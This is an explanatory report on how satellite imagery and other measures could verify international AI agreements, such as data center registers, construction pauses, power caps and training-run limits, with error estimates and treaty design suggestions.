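Inspectors can ask to enter a suspicious building only if an agreement gives them that right. As of early December 2026, no treaty limits AI computing power or requires states to declare their data centers. President Trump and President Xi discussed guardrails for AI in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). By September, fear of catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for their next meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reported that at that meeting they agreed on a dialogue about "super intelligence", their term for AI, and on a channel for incidents.

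Private proposals go much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans large training runs. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a world that delays superintelligence until 2040. In late July more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, quoted in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), asking the US government to support an international effort on tools for pacing AI development. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants Washington to use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

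Before anyone can verify an agreement, its goals must be turned into checkable claims. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, treats this as a separate problem. The wording of those claims also determines how useful satellites are, because images are far better for checking rules about buildings than rules about the calculations inside them.

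### A register of large data centers

A register would require each state to list its data centers above a certain size, with their coordinates and IT power, much as New START required the United States and Russia to exchange data on missiles and bombers. Satellite images are well suited to checking the entries because they show whether a hall stands at the stated place, whether it is finished and roughly how much cooling it has. A state that listed a 300 MW site as 100 MW would very likely be caught.

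Missing entries would be much harder to find, since a state could split its computers among ordinary-looking buildings. But a register would make each discovery matter more. An unlisted data center today is usually one that nobody has catalogued, whereas under a register it would be a breach in itself. The verifier would need to show only that the building was a data center above the threshold, whatever its computers were doing.

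The threshold for listing sites needs a margin for error. Epoch AI says its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. If states had to list sites from 50 MW, an unlisted building that an analyst estimated at 60 MW could easily have a true IT power of 43 to 84 MW, and the state could reply that it was too small to list. Negotiators who worry about 50 MW sites would do better to set the threshold at 25 MW. About nine times out of ten, analysts would estimate a 50 MW site at 36 MW or more, which is above 25 MW even after dividing by 1.4.

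Records of chip imports and sales would still be the best evidence that entries were missing. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the EU, the United States and China already have schemes in which developers report on their own systems, but that these do not replace outside oversight.

### A pause on construction

Satellites are best at checking a ban on building new large data centers. Change detection on free images would flag the cleared land, and the verifier would not need to estimate power. The parties could order a high-resolution image of every listed site on the day the ban began, then resolve any later dispute by comparing that image with a new one.

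An agreement that bans new construction would need to define it. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026), which draws lessons for AI from nuclear verification, calls definitions and mechanics "really annoying (and critical)". Some data halls will be half-finished at any given time, and a state could claim that completing them was not new construction, just as Iran could argue that digging under way when it signed its memorandum was part of the status quo. The agreement could avoid this dispute by listing every unfinished site and banning further outdoor work there, including new cooling units.

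During a pause, an operator could also add computing power that imagery would not show, either by filling an existing hall that has spare cooling or by replacing old chips with new ones. Two of Google's buildings in Omaha with the same power may end up differing tenfold in computing capacity, so a pause would need controls on chip deliveries as well.

A construction pause would be the easiest rule to verify, but it may be one of the hardest to negotiate because it would freeze the gap between sites such as Colossus 2 and Huawei's campus at Horinger. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten throttling to get a deal.

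### A cap on power or chips

Suppose that an agreement caps every site at 200 MW of IT power, and an analyst estimates from cooling equipment that a site has exactly 200 MW. With an error factor of 1.4, the true figure is probably between 143 MW (200 ÷ 1.4) and 280 MW (200 × 1.4), so the estimate does not show whether the site complies. To be reasonably sure of a breach, the verifier needs even the low end of the range to exceed the cap:

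reading ÷ 1.4 > 200 MW, so reading > 280 MW

The table shows how often a site would cross that line if the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with readings as likely to be too high as too low.

| True IT power | Compared with the cap | Chance of a reading above 280 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 160 MW | 20% under | 2% |
| 200 MW | At the cap | 10% |
| 240 MW | 20% over | 28% |
| 300 MW | 50% over | 60% |
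| 400 MW | Double | 91% |

Satellite imagery would therefore catch most states that doubled the permitted power but miss most that exceeded it by 20%. Missing these smaller violations is probably tolerable under the American test of an effectively verifiable treaty, given how fast chips improve.

The bigger problem is false accusations. Companies would have reason to build right up to the cap, and if a state had 50 sites at exactly the 200 MW cap, the estimates for about five would exceed 280 MW by chance. If all 50 were really at 240 MW, about 14 estimates would. The higher count would suggest widespread cheating without showing which sites were responsible. This comparison also assumes that errors are independent from site to site. If a company used one cooling design everywhere, the analyst's formula would be wrong in the same direction at all its sites.

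Analysts can usually count the cooling units, and most of the uncertainty comes from converting that count into megawatts, so taking more pictures would not help much. Visiting one building of each design and reading its electricity meter would improve the estimates for all the others. If that reduced the error factor to 1.1, any estimate above 220 MW would indicate a probable breach.

Negotiators could also cap something that satellites can count, as they did with missile launchers in 1972. An agreement could assign a fixed number of megawatts to each type of cooling unit, like the counting rule in SALT II, and cap the total. The conversion would be just as imprecise, but the two sides would argue about it once, during the negotiations, instead of every time an analyst found a large site. The agreement would also have to ban cooling systems it did not list, or a state could evade the cap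 by switching to a new type or piping its heat into a river.

A cap on chips is much harder to check from satellite imagery. Power use per chip varies so much between sites that, once the error in the power estimate is included, a reading of 200 MW could mean anywhere from 68,000 to 330,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors would have to count the chips, and Wasil and colleagues suggest giving each one a unique identifier that inspectors could compare with a declared list. A cap in megawatts would avoid the need to count chips, but it would become looser over time. If computing per watt keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, a 200 MW site could do about four times as much computing after three years.

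A 200 MW cap would also restrict the United States more than China. Colossus 2, at 1,246 MW, is more than six times the cap, while the three AI buildings operating at Horinger, which total 170 MW, would comply. For that reason, China might like such a cap and the United States would probably refuse it.

### A limit on training runs

Many proposals limit the total number of arithmetic operations a developer can use to train a model. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Some existing models exceeded the proposed limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

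At half its peak speed, one H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 10²⁴ operations take about a billion chip-seconds. The owner can spread these over many chips or a long time.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours |

These times assume that all the chips work together efficiently, which is rare in large clusters, but they show why images are almost useless here. A thousand H100s fit into an ordinary commercial building. A large declared site could pass the limit in an afternoon and look exactly as it did the day before, when its chips were being used to answer users' questions. The short times are also why the draft would allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities.

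A verifier would need records from inside data centers. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat would compare them with lists of chips and ask for access if it found a discrepancy. Satellites would first help locate the sites, because data centers and their power sources are visible from above and a state has to know where a site is before it can demand its logs.

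Scher and Thiergart describe how the records could establish that no banned run took place:

1. The data center keeps a register of what each chip did and when.
2. The verifier reruns a sample of the declared work, in a data center that both sides trust, to check that the register is accurate.
3. The operator shows that the chip-hours left unexplained are too few for a banned run.

Measuring electricity instead would be less intrusive, but they doubt that it could reliably distinguish training from other work if a state was trying to deceive. They also suggest limiting how much data can flow between groups of, say, 128 chips. The chips could still be used to answer questions in text but would be too poorly connected to train a large model together. Inspectors would have to check the cables.

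Most of this technology is not ready. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) notes growing interest in a narrower method, which would confirm that chips are only running permitted models. This could support a complete pause on training. Checking the size of each training run would allow some training to continue, but is probably harder.

*Recent work on AI workload verification*, a summary by a self-described non-expert (David (in Somerville), 2026), points out that without such tools, a training pause today would probably mean switching data centers off and relying on inspectors and satellites. Images are much more useful for checking a shutdown, because turning fans or vapour above a cooling tower would show that a site was running. But a site with 100,000 H100s could complete a banned run in less than three hours. A satellite that passed once a day would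 have about a 12% chance of catching a run that started at a random time, and almost none if the operator knew the satellite's orbit. Removing the chillers and leaving them in the open, as the United States did with the pieces of its B-52 bombers, would be safer because putting them back would take cranes.

### A ban on certain uses

In November, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans must stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how this would work. Images of a command centre or a bombed building cannot show whether an officer or a program chose the target. Evidence would have to come from software, logs and the people involved, and armed forces are very unlikely to give a rival access to these.

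In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today. They would still rate it only "limited" after five years of serious effort, because the weapons move around and governments guard their details closely.

Bans on research would also be hard to check with imagery. The draft by Scher and colleagues would restrict research into more efficient training algorithms, since these could undo a limit on computing power. Such work happens on office computers, so whistleblowers and interviews would be far more useful than satellites.

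### Why the published schemes rank satellites differently

Wasil and colleagues list ten verification methods. Five need no permission from the state under suspicion, three depend on inspections and two depend on special features in chips. Remote sensing is one of the first five, along with whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. They call these five "national technical means", a phrase that has a much narrower meaning in arms control. They value these methods as a "starting point" because governments have decades of experience with them. They expect the methods to reveal large AI infrastructure, but not violations in software or well-organised concealment.

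*Verifying International Agreements on AI* ranks satellites lower. It describes six layers of verification, each of which should be able to establish compliance by itself if fully implemented:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips draw
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
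- national intelligence

The paper lists satellite imagery among 15 supplementary methods outside these layers. It considers each of them either "highly limited in scope" or clearly possible to circumvent even if states implement it well. It adds that imagery could still help indirectly, because hiding a site from satellites takes effort. For example, a state that put a data center underwater might have to hire one of the few companies with the experience to build it, and someone there could reveal the project.

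The boundary between the layers and the supplements is somewhat artificial. National intelligence is one of the six layers, and the paper's examples are human sources, intercepted signals and hacking. But governments also run their own imaging satellites for intelligence, so some imagery arguably belongs in that layer too.

Harack and colleagues take a position between these two. They expect satellites and other unilateral means to show the broad shape of a rival's investment in computing and power, and to stop states from getting away with false declarations. But no state can reliably see the details of another's computations from outside, so they would use equipment inside data centers to verify rules on computation. They estimate that this verification is not possible now but could be after five years of serious effort. They also make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers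 will be able to spread training over many small data centers with little loss, which would make the sites that satellites can recognise less important.

Much of the disagreement arises because the schemes are meant to check different rules. The six layers are for rules on models, data and code, and a picture of a building shows almost nothing about these. Wasil and colleagues also want to detect unauthorised data centers, and imagery is more useful for that. Negotiators who want a register or a construction pause should therefore give satellites more weight than the six-layer scheme does, but its low ranking of them seems right for a training limit.

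### Treaty terms that would help

If parties declared the coordinates of their data centers, analysts could concentrate on finding unlisted ones. But a register of data centers is also a list of targets. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries who want to harm a rival may focus more on data centers. The AI Futures Project proposes a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction", which implies that each side could destroy the other's computers. For the largest sites, though, the register would add little to the risk, since Epoch AI already publishes the locations of 99.

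**Visible cooling equipment.** Missile treaties banned deliberate concealment, but a similar ban would not be enough for data centers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, even though they were not designed to deceive satellites. An agreement would have to require operators to keep cooling units outdoors and uncovered, and to declare the number and model at each site. These would be cooperative technical means, like opening silo doors for a satellite. Owners of unusual designs could let inspectors read a meter instead. During construction, inspectors could also check the building against its plans for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

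Wasil and colleagues suggest commitments not to interfere with satellites, like those in START. For data centers, these would have to extend to commercial images, with parties promising not to ask sellers to delay or withhold pictures of declared sites.

Wasil and colleagues point to the chemical weapons treaty, under which a state that suspects a violation can demand an inspection at short notice. Imagery makes such inspections more efficient by identifying the site to inspect. By contrast, the nuclear test-ban treaty would let inspectors search up to 1,000 square kilometres, because seismic data give only an approximate location.

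Governments are likely to disagree about the number of inspections. Daley recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and the treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests. Daley describes both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept. In the example of the 200 MW cap, seven visits a year would be enough to check all five sites whose readings exceed 280 MW by chance, but three would not.

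An agreement must also say what happens when a state refuses a visit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests treating refusal as a breach of procedure, or presuming that it indicates a real violation. Without such a rule, the verifier would be in the IAEA's position at Isfahan, with images of trucks at a tunnel entrance but no access to the tunnel.

### Secrecy, military sites and unequal access

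Images of chillers reveal little that could not be seen from a passing aircraft, whereas an inspector inside a data center might learn which chips a company uses, how it connects them and when it is training a new model. This is a strong reason to learn as much as possible from imagery before asking for access.

Better analysis weakens that advantage, though. Daley argues that AI tools let a verifier detect more and also infer more about matters the agreement does not cover. Software that checked every site weekly against a power cap would also record how fast each company was expanding. More broadly, he argues that the familiar problems of verification make one another worse. Each extra measure of assurance may expose valuable information, protecting that information leaves doubt, and domestic opponents can use the doubt to demand still more assurance.

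Military data centers are the hardest case, because exempting them would let a state move its chips to an army base, while including them would require letting inspectors onto the base. Harack and colleagues advise governments to stop putting AI facilities next to sensitive equipment such as advanced weapons, so that later inspections would expose less. They also want research on data centers in containers, which inspectors could check before the army moved them to a secret location. Satellites could not help track a container, so the monitoring equipment would have to travel inside it.

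Few governments have satellites that can resolve 10 cm details, so most would have to buy images or trust someone else's. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that weaker states could rely on stronger ones. If the United States and China both joined an agreement, a third country could expect each to watch the other closely, because each would want to expose a breach. The argument is weaker if the two agree to overlook something, or if one makes an accusation but keeps its evidence secret. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, those two countries would be the initial members of the governing council, and other states would have to take much of their evidence on trust.

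Commercial images are a partial remedy. Epoch AI, a private group with no satellites, has estimated the power of 99 data centers, and a foreign ministry with a modest budget could do the same for the sites on a register. Sharp images usually cost up to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At that price, monthly images of 99 sites averaging about one square kilometre would cost less than a million dollars a year. A small state could then check a cap for itself to within a factor of 1.4.
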